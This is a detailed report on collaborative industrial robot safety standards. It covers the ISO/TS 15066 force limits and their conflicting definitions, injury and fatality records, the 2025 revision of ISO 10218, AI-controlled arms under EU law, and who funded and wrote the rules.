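Whether the clamping or the impact limit applies depends on whether contact is quasi-static or transient, and the specification defines these terms twice. On page 2, contact is quasi-static if the robot can trap the body part and transient if the body part can recoil. Page 16 adds that quasi-static contact lasts for an extended period and transient contact is short. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues show in *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (2022) that many real accidents fit neither pair of definitions properly.

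Suppose a worker's hand is flat on a table when the robot's arm comes down on it. Most modern collaborative robots detect the collision and back off, so the hand is free again within a fraction of a second. The contact is quasi-static under the first definition because the hand was trapped against the table, so the limit is 140 newtons. But an integrator can also call the contact transient because it was brief, and use a limit of 280 newtons. A white paper from the TÜV Austria Group, a testing company, counts contact as transient if it lasts no more than half a second and the person can then withdraw. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) likewise allowed 280 newtons on the back of the hand for the first half-second and 140 after that.

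Calling the contact transient also lets the integrator use the speed formula, which requires choosing a mass for the hand. The specification gives 0.6 kilograms, but a hand on a table can't move, so its mass should arguably be infinite. Kirschner and colleagues calculated the permitted speeds for four commercial robots, from KUKA, Techman, Universal Robots and Franka Emika. Each could move at around 1.3 metres per second if the hand's mass was 0.6 kilograms, but only at about 0.3 to 0.4 metres per second if it was infinite.

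They then ran each robot into a gauge at two positions. They didn't test the higher speeds because they expected forces above 500 newtons, the most the gauge could take. At the lower speeds, the forces ranged from 228 to 427 newtons, and five of the eight results were above the 280 newtons calculated from the formula. The force also depended on the arm's position. At the same speed, the KUKA robot produced 368 newtons close to its base and 279 further out.

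For the Franka robot they also tried a more exact estimate of its effective mass, which was lower and so permitted a higher speed, 0.55 metres per second. At that speed the robot exceeded the limit by even more. Better data on mass couldn't solve the problem, because the formula assumes the robot coasts into the hand. A real robot keeps driving until it detects the contact and brakes, and how long that takes depends on its sensors and controller.

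For contact with the back, however, the formula usually overestimated the force by more than 100 newtons, so it would have slowed the robots unnecessarily.

These figures are a rough guide because they cover only two positions per robot. One of the researchers, Sami Haddadin, held shares in Franka Emika, although the results were unfavorable to its robot. Anyone can check the finding about the definitions by comparing the two pages, without relying on the measurements. Two competent integrators could assess the same robot over the same table, both cite the specification, and arrive at speeds that differ by a factor of three or four.

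Measuring avoids the formula, but the integrator still has to choose between 140 and 280 newtons. Measuring also takes time. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 50 minutes to find a safe speed for one position and one body part, and estimated more than five hours for three positions and two body parts. They concluded that repeating the measurements after every change makes flexible robot cells uneconomic. DGUV, however, thinks that measuring a few selected contacts is enough in a well-planned application.

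Kirschner and colleagues proposed separate terms: "constrained" and "unconstrained" for whether the body part can move, and "dynamic" and "quasi-static" for the phases of the force. They also suggested that integrators start from maps of the forces a given robot produces at different speeds and positions, which would reduce the number of trials. Herbster, Behrens and Elkmann (2023), in *Modeling the Contact Force in Constrained Human-Robot Collisions*, instead built a computer model to predict the forces on a trapped body part. Its predictions agreed with experiments on some robots but not others.

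### What the speed formula leaves out

In January 2026, after ISO had carried the contact limits unchanged into its full standard, Zanella and colleagues re-examined the case of a trapped hand. They point out that the specification deals with clamping only by lowering the force limit, while its collision model still lets the body part move away. For the 12-kilogram robot, putting 140 newtons into the ordinary formula gives a speed of 0.68 metres per second for the hand. If the hand can't move, the correct speed is 0.15. The same correction lowers the speed for the chest only from 0.29 to 0.26, because its 40-kilogram mass barely moves during the impact anyway. The formula is therefore least accurate for the hands, the body part a robot is most likely to trap.

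Other researchers think the formula is too strict. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, call it "severely conservative" for two main reasons. One is that it treats every collision as fully inelastic, meaning the robot and the body part don't bounce apart, although real collisions are somewhere between that and a perfect bounce. Zanella and colleagues convincingly answer that the force peaks when the tissue is most compressed, so any bounce comes after the harm has happened.

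The other objection, about the robot's mass, is stronger. An arm's effective mass, or how heavy it feels in a collision, depends on its posture and the direction of the blow. The formula uses a single number in every case, half the moving mass plus the payload. Zanella and colleagues compared this number with a direction-dependent estimate for a Franka arm in many positions. Using the single number cut the average permitted speed by between 10 per cent for the hands and 44 per cent for the legs. The formula is therefore too cautious on average, but in some positions the effective mass is higher than the single number and the permitted speed is too high to protect people.

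The model also covers only collisions. When a person and a robot carry a panel together, the load on the person's joints may last for minutes and recur all day. Zanella and colleagues found little in the standards about the strain this could cause.

Few installations can detect which part of the body the robot is about to touch, or whether something behind that part could trap it. Bricher and Müller observe that integrators therefore usually pick one constant speed, low enough for the most restrictive contact possible at that workplace. Zanella and colleagues calculate that this speed is 0.10 metres per second for the Franka arm if the worst case is a trapped face. A robot that could reliably detect that it was about to brush against a free arm or back could move more than ten times as fast.

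## Factory use and the rewritten standard, 2016 to 2026

In 2016, ISO published contact limits that gave buyers and sellers of lightweight arms agreed numbers to design to. Manufacturing Dive reports that the research firm Omdia put worldwide shipments of cobots in 2025 at nearly 150,000 and the market at more than $3.5 billion. If both figures cover the same sales, the average arm cost about $23,000. Any estimate of cobots' share of all industrial robots would be rough, because vendors decide for themselves which arms to call cobots.

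Sales are also a poor guide to how people and robots work together. A firm can buy a light arm and fence it off because its tool is sharp, or keep a heavy conventional robot and use laser scanners so that people can enter its workspace.

### Unfenced arms and shared tasks

ISO's definition of a collaborative application requires a robot and a worker to share a space during at least one task, but not to work on the same job. It can therefore cover an unfenced arm that loads parts into a machine while a worker packs boxes nearby, as well as an arm that holds a panel while a worker screws it down.

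Michaelis, Siebert-Evenstone and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative or Simply Uncaged?*, observed that little was known about how manufacturers used cobots or trained people to work with them, so they interviewed nine manufacturing experts. Nine interviews can show some of the ways cobots are used, but not how common each one is. No available survey counts how many arms share a task with a person and how many just work without a cage.

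Matthias Umbreit writes in an article for IBF Solutions that power and force limiting has become much more important in practice and that installations that use it usually have no fence. His example of contact is a person who involuntarily reaches into the robot's work area. The designers have planned for this contact, but it is still an accident and not part of the job.

Firms have practical reasons to remove the fence without having people and robots share tasks. Removing it saves floor space even if the division of work stays the same. A shared task keeps a person within the arm's reach for the whole shift, so the integrator has to set the speed for the worst contact that could happen there. Zanella and colleagues calculated that this speed could be as low as 0.10 metres per second, at which the worker might finish sooner alone. The 2016 specification was also unclear enough that two readings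 could give speeds for the same arm that differed by a factor of three or four.

A new product can require a new risk assessment and hours of new measurements. This may be why Freddy Kuo, chairman of Luminys, told Manufacturing Dive that cobots are easiest to introduce in large plants with steady, predictable processes. That is disappointing, because cobots were supposed to suit small batches and varied products. Many small and medium-sized American manufacturers had not yet installed any.

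The effect on workers varied too. *Boundary Crossings* (Pietrykowski and Folster, 2019) studied three car-industry firms that had bought cobots to cope with labour shortages, improve quality or reduce waste. It describes three effects on workers' agency, meaning roughly their control over their own work. The cobots displaced some tasks, enhanced what workers could do in others, and sometimes expanded their role. How each workplace was organised also influenced the outcome, so the same type of cobot can improve one job and make another worse.

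### How many people robots have killed

Two different counts of robot-related deaths in the United States come from NIOSH. When the agency opened a robotics research centre in October 2017, it announced that it had identified 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (2017). *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, by the NIOSH researcher Layne (2023), found only 41, although it covered two more years.

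Both counts used the same federal census of fatal injuries at work, according to ISHN's *NIOSH announces new robotics research center*. Layne doesn't mention the earlier figure, but the counts most likely differ because they used different definitions of a robot death. The census had no separate code for robots, so Layne searched its written descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", read every case he found, and kept only those in which a robot was involved. He left out cases in which somebody who normally worked with a robot died in another way.

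Layne's figure is the better one to use because he published his method. He believes it is too low, since some descriptions were very short and his search terms omitted words such as "manipulator".

The deaths Layne found closely resemble the die-casting accident of 1984. In 32 of the 41 cases, the robot struck the person while moving under its own power. In at least 24, somebody was doing maintenance on the robot, often to clear a jam, clean a sensor or look for a fault. Thirty-four of the robots were stationary, and most seem to have been conventional industrial machines. To prevent such deaths, Layne recommends keeping people out of the guarded area and shutting off and locking the power before anyone goes in for non-routine work. Limits on contact force would have made little difference, because these robots were not designed to touch people.

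The number of deaths hardly changed over the period, at seven to nine in each block of five or six years, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. If the number of robots in American factories grew similarly, the risk per robot fell. It may have fallen even further than the recorded deaths suggest, because the census allowed longer descriptions from 2011, which made later cases easier to find. But Layne calculated no rates, and his data end a year after ISO/TS 15066 was published, too early to show its effect.

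### Injuries that were not fatal

The largest collection of robot injury claims comes from Ohio. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, ran a keyword search of the state insurance system's records and found 2,399 possible cases. The system covers about two-thirds of Ohio's workers. Three reviewers read each case and agreed that 1,076 involved a robot.

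Most of the injuries were minor. In 85 per cent of the claims the worker missed no more than a week of work, and the median cost was $532. Cuts and bruises were the most common diagnoses. But six cases of permanent total disability made up about half of the total cost of $8.3 million.

Many of the claims did not involve a moving robot hitting someone. Contact limits can't prevent overexertion injuries, which made up about a fifth of the claims and happened, for example, when workers repeatedly lifted robot parts or loaded workpieces. About a tenth of the claims came from falls, slips and trips. In at least 202 cases, the robot had no power at the time.

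Suresh and colleagues classified three-quarters of the claims as involving robotic arms in collaborative applications. That category almost certainly includes many conventional robots, because it covered work such as assembly, material handling, inspection and welding, and the data begin seven years before Universal Robots sold its first arm. The figure therefore doesn't show that cobots cause most robot injuries. Reviewers identified 150 caged robots and 336 uncaged ones, but in 590 cases the descriptions were too vague to tell whether the robot was caged.

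In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) analysed 77 reports of severe injuries that employers sent to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. They concluded that workplaces need more guards, as well as collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot. If contact still happens, they would give priority to preventing finger amputations. This fits DGUV's experience that a trapped hand or forearm is usually the decisive case in a risk assessment.

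### Did the standards reduce injuries?

The number of robot claims in Ohio fell by 51 per cent between 2001 and 2020, and claims with at least eight days off work fell by 61 per cent. Suresh and colleagues note that robot standards appeared in 2006, 2011, 2012 and 2016, and suggest that the decline may be evidence that these standards worked.

It is weak evidence. The researchers had no reliable employee numbers for every firm, so they could count claims but not calculate rates. Fewer claims could mean safer robots, or fewer people working near robots in the insured firms. In manufacturing, claims fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020, but the pandemic disrupted factory work in 2020. The period also starts well before the 2006 standard. American firms had until June 2002 to bring old robot cells up to the minimum that the 1999 edition of R15.06 required, so that edition may explain part of the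 decline. Better sensors and controllers may also explain part of it, although firms might have adopted them more slowly without a standard.

Robots can also reduce injuries by taking over heavy work, whatever safety standard they follow. Suresh and colleagues cite a German study by Gihleb and colleagues (2022) that linked robots to a 4 per cent fall in the physical intensity of jobs and a 5 per cent fall in disability.

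No available study isolates the effect of the standards on injuries. A convincing one would need data on how many hours people spent near robots and which edition each installation followed. It would also have to account for voluntary adoption, since careful firms probably adopt the standards sooner and would have had fewer accidents anyway. The case for the standards therefore still rests mostly on engineering arguments and the pain measurements, and much less on accident records.

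### What changed in the 2025 edition

ISO published the third edition of ISO 10218 in February 2025, fourteen years after the second. Part 2 alone has over 250 pages, and Umbreit says this length will certainly not make work easier in design offices.

Much of the added length spells out what the old text had only implied. *Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025) gives the example of lifting. An arm that swings a heavy part has to withstand forces well above the part's weight, but the 2011 edition never required a safety margin for this. Shea knows of no case in which the omission caused trouble, because an arm without such a margin would not work. She thinks the written requirement is useful because it lets buyers compare manufacturers who all claim to meet the same standard.

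The gaps in functional safety, the part of safety that depends on the control system, mattered more. The new Part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, while the 2011 edition explicitly required only a few. Nelson Shea wrote that every robot manufacturer had gaps to close.

Part 2 lists almost every conceivable safety function of a robot application and marks each as mandatory, conditional or optional. One mandatory function keeps the robot to a reduced speed of no more than 250 millimetres per second, the same figure the American committee had recommended for programmers in 1986.

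Another new function is the "normal stop", used for example at the end of a shift. According to IBF Solutions, it must bring the machine to rest safely, without dropping what the gripper is holding. The committee hopes workers will stop using the emergency stop button as an ordinary off switch.

Some of the new requirements will take manufacturers more effort. For example, they now have to explain to integrators how to make the robot's speed limit apply to the combined movement of the arm and an external axis, such as a rail that moves the robot's whole base. If a controller limits the arm to 250 millimetres per second relative to its base, and the rail carries the base at 500 in the same direction, the tool passes a bystander at 750.

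### Class I and Class II robots

Under the old standard, a small arm needed the same control reliability as one that could lift a car body. The new Part 1 divides robots into two classes. According to Jacek Taczała, a product manager at Mitsubishi Electric, a Class I robot weighs no more than 10 kilograms, can exert no more than 50 newtons of force and can move no faster than 250 millimetres per second. Every other industrial robot is in Class II.

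Class I robots usually need only performance level b for their safety functions. This level permits up to ten dangerous failures per million hours, ten times as many as level d. The reasoning, which Matthias also gave in his 2013 talk, is that a robot's controls can be allowed to fail more often if the robot can't do much harm.

Manufacturers need to agree on how to measure a robot's force before they can decide whether it belongs in Class I. An arm's force depends on its posture, so two firms could test the same robot and get different results. Part 1 therefore includes a test method for maximum force, as ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* notes.

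The classes bring back fixed numerical limits like those of 2006, which the committee removed in 2011, but the limits now determine how reliable a robot's controls must be rather than whether it can touch people at all. The integrator still has to check the application. Fifty newtons is below every force limit in ISO/TS 15066, the lowest of which is 65 newtons for the face. But if a Class I arm presses a metal edge against a tenth of a square centimetre of skin with that force, the pressure is 500 newtons per square centimetre, more than twice the clamping limit for the more sensitive site on the back of the hand.

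Few robots are likely to qualify for Class I. Umbreit expects the vast majority to be in Class II. The four commercial cobots that Kirschner and colleagues tested all ran faster than 250 millimetres per second, so they would not qualify unless their manufacturers limited their speed.

### Cybersecurity

ISO/TS 15066 had required a password for the safety settings and a code that changed whenever the settings changed. These measures deal well with an employee who raises a speed limit to save time, but a skilled intruder is harder to stop, and security researchers have shown that attackers can alter robots' safety settings.

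The 2025 edition adds cybersecurity requirements, but only where cybersecurity affects the robot's safety. This is a sensible boundary for a safety committee, because a changed force limit can break someone's hand, while a stolen production plan costs a firm money. Kuo points out that some cobots now exchange data with AI systems in the cloud, and each such connection gives an intruder another possible way in.

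### The end of the "collaborative robot"

The new edition put most of ISO/TS 15066 into Part 2 and the requirements for the robot itself into Part 1. Umbreit lists three types of collaboration in the new text: hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. He omits the monitored stop, one of the four methods in the 2011 edition, though Manufacturing Dive still counts it. Umbreit is the better source because he is a committee member. Leaving out the monitored stop also makes sense, because a robot that stands still whenever a person is present isn't collaborating in the ordinary sense.

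His summary is also relevant to the dispute about trapped hands. He distinguishes quasi-static from transient contact only by whether the body part can move away, and doesn't mention how long the contact lasts. On this reading, a hand caught against a table would always get the stricter limit of 140 newtons, even if the robot backed off at once. A short summary can't settle what the standard requires, but it suggests how at least one of the committee's experts understands the terms.

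The merger may not be permanent. Nelson Shea wrote in May 2025 that ISO/TS 15066 would eventually become its own standard.

The working group advises against the word "cobot" because "there is no such thing", according to *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, an ELE Times article supplied by the chip manufacturer Analog Devices. Any robot can work in a collaborative application if it has the right equipment around it. John Jakomin, chief engineer of Slip Robotics, called the change of vocabulary an "overdue correction" in Manufacturing Dive.

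Under the new wording, a manufacturer can offer only an arm with functions useful in a collaborative application. Somebody still has to assess the tool, the workpiece, the layout and the people. The older editions also required this assessment, but a buyer who sees "collaborative robot" in a catalogue may conclude that the arm is safe to work beside as delivered.

Part 2 now also separates the robot application from the "robot cell", which is the application together with whatever protects people from it. A cell doesn't need a fence, since scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions may be enough.

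Nelson Shea warns that many firms buy an arm and build the installation themselves, and may assume that Part 2 doesn't apply to them. Its requirements apply to integration, whoever does it. A small workshop that bolts a gripper onto a cobot is therefore an integrator, and must produce for its own staff the manual and risk assessment it would expect from a supplier.

### Legal status in December 2026

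In the United States, the new text is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. A3 is the Association for Advancing Automation, the successor to the RIA. RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) reported that when ISO published the international edition, Canada was also preparing to adopt it, as CSA Z434. R15.06 remains voluntary, and OSHA's technical manual still describes the 2012 edition.

In Europe, the new edition will give a presumption of conformity under the Machinery Directive for less than five months. It joined the list of standards that support the directive only in September 2026, and the European Commission will repeal the whole list when the Machinery Regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027.

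The Commission intends to prevent a gap by publishing a new list under the regulation. According to IBF Solutions' *New Machinery Regulation*, the Commission was still preparing this list in late October and expected to publish it before the end of 2026. The list should include the vast majority of the more than 800 standards that support the directive. If the list is late, a manufacturer can still build to ISO 10218 but will have to show by other means that the machine meets the law.

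A standard may also keep only part of its legal effect. The regulation adds some requirements that the directive lacked, such as protecting machines against "corruption", meaning accidental or deliberate interference with their software and data. The European standards bodies have been checking whether each standard covers the new requirements. If one does not, the Commission can list it with a restriction, so that following the standard gives no presumption of conformity with the requirement it misses. In October the Commission showed what such a restriction might look like for a standard on machines that roll plastics and rubber. ISO 10218 may avoid a restriction on corruption if its cybersecurity clauses cover enough of the new requirement.

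In 2021 CEN and Cenelec asked for 36 months instead of 30 to adapt the standards, but the legislators refused. The Commission then set a deadline of 20 January 2026 for the most urgent new standards, and the two bodies missed the deadline for some of them.

Manufacturers wanted more time as well. In January 2026, CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) called for a delay of the cybersecurity requirements until December 2027, to match the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products. The signatories argued that manufacturers would otherwise have to comply twice for much the same purpose. They have a reasonable complaint about paperwork, but a delay would leave new machines without these legal protections for almost another year.

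For now, both editions of the robot standard are in use. Nelson Shea expected the 2011 edition to be withdrawn in spring 2027 and advised manufacturers to comply with the new one by then.

### Robots that walk

ISO 10218 covers robot arms, most of which are fixed in place. It excludes, for example, the hazards of mobility when an arm is part of a driverless truck. The United States has a separate standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08, but neither standard was written for machines that can fall over.

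Stopping the robot is the most basic protective measure in the robot standards, but it may not be safe with walking robots. A fixed arm can stop, hold its position with brakes and lose power without endangering anyone. A robot on two legs needs power and constant small movements to stay upright, so cutting its power may make it fall on the person the stop was meant to protect.

If a 60-kilogram robot topples and its centre of mass falls by 80 centimetres, it releases about 470 joules. The 2002 edition of the general standard for machine guards allowed a powered guard with a protective function to carry only 10 joules. The separation distance would also have to grow, because a robot 1.7 metres tall can hit someone 1.7 metres away by falling.

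ISO has a project, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to keep their balance. The standard has to define a safe state for a robot that can't simply switch off. The robot could slowly sit down, but that takes time and requires working motors and sensors. A fault in those parts may be the reason it has to stop.

### Arms that learned models control

A conventional robot repeats a fixed program, so the integrator can follow its path, find the places where the arm could trap a hand and measure the force there. A robot controlled by a learned model, such as a neural network that chooses movements from camera images, may take a path that nobody has seen before. Jasmeet Singh of the technology company Infosys told Manufacturing Dive that cobots can already recognise objects and adapt their movements to them.

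Part of the existing method still works when a learned model controls the arm. The safety functions for speed, force and working area are separate from the program and stop the arm whenever it exceeds a limit, whatever gave the command. DGUV already tells integrators to test at the worst values these functions permit rather than the values the program normally uses. An integrator can therefore know how fast the arm can move even if the model is completely unreliable.

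This doesn't help with everything the model might do. If the model could direct the robot to pick up any object on a bench, the integrator would have to consider a screwdriver held point first as well as a sponge. The definition of a robot application includes its workpieces, its task program and its intended use, and a general-purpose robot may have no fixed list of any of these.

But when the learned model itself provides the protection, for example by recognising people in a camera image so that the arm can slow down, an error removes the safeguard. European law has begun to draw this distinction. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, explains that an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems intended solely for automation or better performance don't count. A network that detects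 people would therefore qualify, but one that only steers the arm probably would not, even though the arm's movements could hurt someone.

The same regulation moved the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines out of the AI Act and into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that this should spare manufacturers from needing two separate conformity assessments for one machine. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write the detailed requirements, more than eighteen months after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply. Until then, manufacturers may rely on harmonised standards made for the AI Act, where these exist.

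The Commission has also asked CEN and Cenelec for standards on machines with "self-evolving behaviour", and on safety functions that depend on self-evolving components. According to EUROGIP, no harmonised standards on AI were available under the Machinery Regulation in August 2026. A manufacturer that wants to use a learned model to protect people from a robot still has to meet the regulation's general safety requirements, but must work out for itself how to prove that the model is reliable enough.

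## Who wrote the robot rules and who paid for the evidence

Companies, insurers, laboratories and a few public officials produced the robot standards, including the limit of 140 newtons on how hard a robot may press on a trapped hand. No parliament set that limit. Some of those involved sold robots, which raises the question of whether they wrote the rules for their own products.

The organisations involved had different powers. A trade association represents the companies that pay it to promote their industry, and it may also write standards. A research consortium is a temporary partnership that a funder pays to develop or test something. It can publish results but has no vote on a standard. A formal standards committee, such as ISO's robot committee ISO/TC 299, does not pay for experiments, but only its members and the national bodies behind them can turn a draft into an ISO document.

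The same people moved between all of these groups. Björn Matthias worked for ABB, which took part in ISO's working group on industrial robot safety. An EU-funded consortium supported his research, and he wrote a history of the standards with Jeff Fryman of the Robotic Industries Association (RIA).

### The American trade association

According to *New Robot Safety Standard Approved* (2013), published by the Robotic Industries Association (RIA), the association dates from 1974 and included robot manufacturers, component suppliers, integrators, robot users, universities and consultants. It described itself as best known for the American robot safety standard, R15.06. It also collected sales statistics, ran a trade show, sold the standard through its bookshop and offered training in robot safety. The RIA therefore gained both when firms bought robots and when they took the standard seriously.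 It has since merged into A3, along with its sister associations for machine vision and motion control.

ANSI approves a standard only if the interests it directly affects have reached "substantial agreement", which means much more than a simple majority but not necessarily unanimity. The Robotic Industries Association's *American National Standard for Industrial Robots and Robot Systems* (1999) lists the 33 seats on the committee that approved the third edition. Companies that used robots, such as Ford, Caterpillar and two parts of General Motors, held about ten. Robot manufacturers such as ABB and Motoman held about six. The United Auto Workers had one seat, as did one insurer, Liberty Mutual. Neither OSHA nor NIOSH had a seat, although a scientist from Sandia National Laboratories, a federal research centre, chaired the committee.

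A separate subcommittee of 46 people wrote the text. The union's representative seems to have been a member, but the insurer's name isn't on the list. The foreword suggests an employer's view of accidents. It says that people are, "from a practical standpoint", ultimately responsible for their own safety, and that "safety cannot be regulated by a book". This is hard to reconcile with the standard's own risk assessment, which puts design and safeguards ahead of training. The foreword isn't part of the standard, though, and it also calls for a conscious effort from manufacturers, integrators and users.

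When the 1999 text became the basis of ISO 10218, the American working group helped draft the international standard and planned to adopt it as the next R15.06, as Nelson Shea explained in *ANSI/RIA R15.06 in Revision* (2012). The United States and Canada added requirements for robot users because ISO's machine safety standards address only suppliers. Nelson Shea considered a worldwide text a "tremendous advantage" because a firm could use the same robot design almost anywhere.

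The American government declined to take over the standard. Nelson Shea told Contreras and Demaitre that she and Fryman once asked OSHA to adopt the 1999 edition. She said the agency answered that "robots are not our problem", because other hazards killed and maimed far more people, and told the industry to keep writing standards. This is one side's recollection, but it fits the small number of robot deaths that NIOSH later counted.

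In 2017 OSHA and NIOSH formed an alliance with the RIA, partly to improve the two agencies' expertise in robotics, according to Robotics 24/7's *Robotic Industries Association announces new alliance with OSHA, NIOSH*. This probably helped inspectors, but an agency that learns about robots from the industry is in a weaker position to question the industry's standard.

The association also has a reason to present the record favourably. Its standards director, Carole Franklin, told Robotics & Automation News (2017) that the industry had "a great track record of safety dating back to 1961". Maren Roush of A3 told Mehta (2025), in *Updated Standard for Industrial Robots Covers Safety, Offers Clarification*, that the standards had given robots a much better record than other machinery, a claim that the injury records can't confirm.

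### The convenor and the robot manufacturers

Roberta Nelson Shea chaired the American robot safety committee for 23 years and then led the introduction of ISO/TS 15066 as convenor of the ISO working group, according to Machine Design's *Roberta Nelson Shea*.

Her employers matter because Universal Robots became one of the main beneficiaries of the new rules. In July 2012, a year after ISO published the four methods of collaboration, she ran a team of safety consultants at Applied Manufacturing Technologies in Michigan. Control Design reported that she was at Universal Robots by November 2016, nine months after ISO/TS 15066 came out. She therefore did at least part of the work on collaboration before joining a robot manufacturer, but she was working for one when her group began the revision that led to the 2025 edition.

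ISO/TC 299 had six working groups in 2017, and hers was the only one whose convenor came from a robot manufacturer, according to euRobotics' *Standardisation Newsletter* (2017). Academics or a robotics association led the others. A convenor runs the meetings and can influence which problems the group tackles first, but national bodies cast the votes. No available document shows that she altered a requirement to suit her employer, and the 2025 edition made extra work for every robot manufacturer, including hers.

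ABB had connections in more places. In 2013 Matthias listed the company's work in both the ISO working group and the corresponding committee at DIN, the German standards body. ABB also led the research consortium that supported him. In 2019 the chair of the whole ISO robot committee also came from ABB, according to Owen-Hill's *How Safety Levels Are Decided for Cobots* (2019), published on the blog of the gripper manufacturer Robotiq.

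Car makers, like robot manufacturers, wanted robots to be allowed to touch people, and had supported the idea from the beginning. General Motors helped pay for the first cobots, and a Honda safety specialist sat on the committee. Stephan Bürkner of Daimler explained why in the journal of KAN, the German commission on occupational safety and standardisation. Equipment that detects people needs such large safety distances that he thought it barely viable, and more a substitute for the fence than collaboration. Daimler's safety concept therefore treated a "controlled collision" as the worst case and tried to prevent even that by design. A car maker pays for both injuries to its workers and lost production, so it has some reason to want limits that are neither too loose nor too strict.

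### Who paid for the research

The clearest link between a research consortium and the standards is ROSETTA, a project on robots that could work with people. ABB led it from March 2009 to February 2013. It cost €10.4 million, of which the EU paid €7.5 million (project record, *ROSETTA*). One aim was to give robots knowledge of how they could injure people. According to the EU's research database, the methods for safe physical contact would be "subject to standardisation efforts" (CORDIS's *Developing "human-centric" technology for industrial robots*).

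In their 2012 paper, Fryman and Matthias acknowledge ROSETTA's support for Matthias, an ABB researcher closely involved with the standard, so public money helped pay for his work. It is harder to show that ROSETTA changed the standard's text. Matthias, Oberer-Treitz and Ding (2014) used ROSETTA money to build a test rig with known mass and stiffness for measuring robot impacts. Integrators now use a gauge on a spring for much the same purpose, but this doesn't prove a connection, because the German insurers' institute was developing its own measuring devices at the time.

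Later EU projects reported more direct contributions. According to EFFRA, a European association for manufacturing research, members of the ROSSINI project said an ISO document had adopted their method for assessing brief contacts. Projects have an incentive to report such successes to their funders. ROSSINI also came too late to influence the 2016 limits.

The evidence behind those limits came mainly from the German accident insurers. Employers in Germany must insure their workers with them, and they pay for treatment and pensions after an accident at work. BGHM covers the wood and metal industries, and DGUV is the umbrella organisation. The insurers don't sell robots, and they pay for the injuries if a limit is too lenient, so they have more reason than manufacturers to find out what contact does to the body.

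The insurers aren't completely neutral. Employers finance them, and some of those employers want to use cobots. Robots that take over heavy lifting might also save insurers money on back injuries. Both considerations could make insurers more willing to accept contact between robots and workers, though nothing shows that they affected the limits.

KANBrief reports that one of the insurers' expert committees asked for a research project because the robot standards lacked adequate requirements and test methods for collisions. Researchers could supply data on force and injury, but someone had to decide how much physical strain was tolerable for workers. In 2009 the metalworking insurer, which would pay the claims, made that decision itself. In 2010 the insurers expected the content of ISO/TS 15066 to enter Part 2 of ISO 10218 within three years, but it took fifteen.

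The table shows who paid for the main pieces of research and what is known about their use.

| Research | Who paid | Who did it | Known use in the ISO texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature review and laboratory checks, published 2009 | German accident insurers | The insurers' institute | Basis of the force limits |
| ROSETTA, 2009–2013 | The EU and the project partners | Consortium led by ABB | No requirement clearly traceable to it |
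| Pain study, 2011–2014 | DGUV | University of Mainz with the insurers' institute | Pressure limits for clamping |
| Review of published evidence, 2014 | KAN | Fraunhofer IFF | None documented |
| Clamping and impact tests, 2015–2019 | BGHM and DGUV | Fraunhofer IFF | None yet in the limits of 2025 |

At least one regulator, Britain's Health and Safety Executive, also had the draft limits examined.

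The path from the Mainz pain study to the specification is unusually well documented. The ISO committee met at the university in June 2012, the month the main tests began. In 2013 Matthias Umbreit of BGHM was already planning a new annex based on the results. DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* names DGUV as the funder and leaves the use of the findings to the ISO committee. According to DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015), "specific pressure values" were then selected from the distribution. The choice of the 75th percentile determined how many people would feel pain at the limit, but no available source identifies who proposed it.

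BGHM helped pay for evidence, took part in writing the rules and issued some of the first certificates for collaborative robots. An outside expert might have noticed a mistake sooner than an organisation with a stake at every stage. But the insurers also paid for the later tests in Magdeburg, which cast doubt on the Mainz pressures, and they would have had little reason to do so if they had wanted only to defend their earlier work.

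### Did manufacturers write rules for their own products?

Manufacturers clearly helped to write the text, and the decision to allow contact created a market for them. But according to Owen-Hill, the committee moved the contact limits in ISO/TS 15066 from the onset of injury in early drafts to the onset of pain, which makes robots slower. At a conference in 2018, Esben Østergaard of Universal Robots called the limits "super-conservative, bordering on the ridiculous". His company would probably not have accepted them if it had controlled the committee.

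A manufacturer may object to any limit that slows its robots, so Østergaard's complaint doesn't prove that the limits are strict enough. At the same conference, Jeff Burnstein, of the trade association A3, described how a supposedly safe cobot had almost broken his hand.

In the 2025 edition, the committee neither relaxed the limits, as Østergaard would have liked, nor lowered the chest and belly limits to match the Magdeburg results. This looks more like caution or delay than a victory for either side. ISO/TC 299 now has a working group on biomechanical data, and the *Annual Report 2025* (2025) of NSAI, the Irish standards body, lists a new project on contact thresholds, ISO 15066-1.

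The most important of several checks on manufacturers is the voting system. Each of the 33 participating countries in ISO/TC 299 has one vote, and companies have none. But each country forms its position in a national committee, and a multinational company can join several of these. The Irish committee's 27 member organisations include ABB, KUKA, safety equipment suppliers, eight universities and the national safety authority, but no trade unions. If other small countries have similar committees, the votes are less independent than they appear.

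A vote also comes late, after the experts at the international meetings have settled most of the text. In 2025, Ireland sent one person to two of the working group's four meetings and nobody to the other two, and its robot committee voted in 17 of 28 international ballots. A large manufacturer can afford to send someone to every meeting, and over several years this may matter more than a vote.

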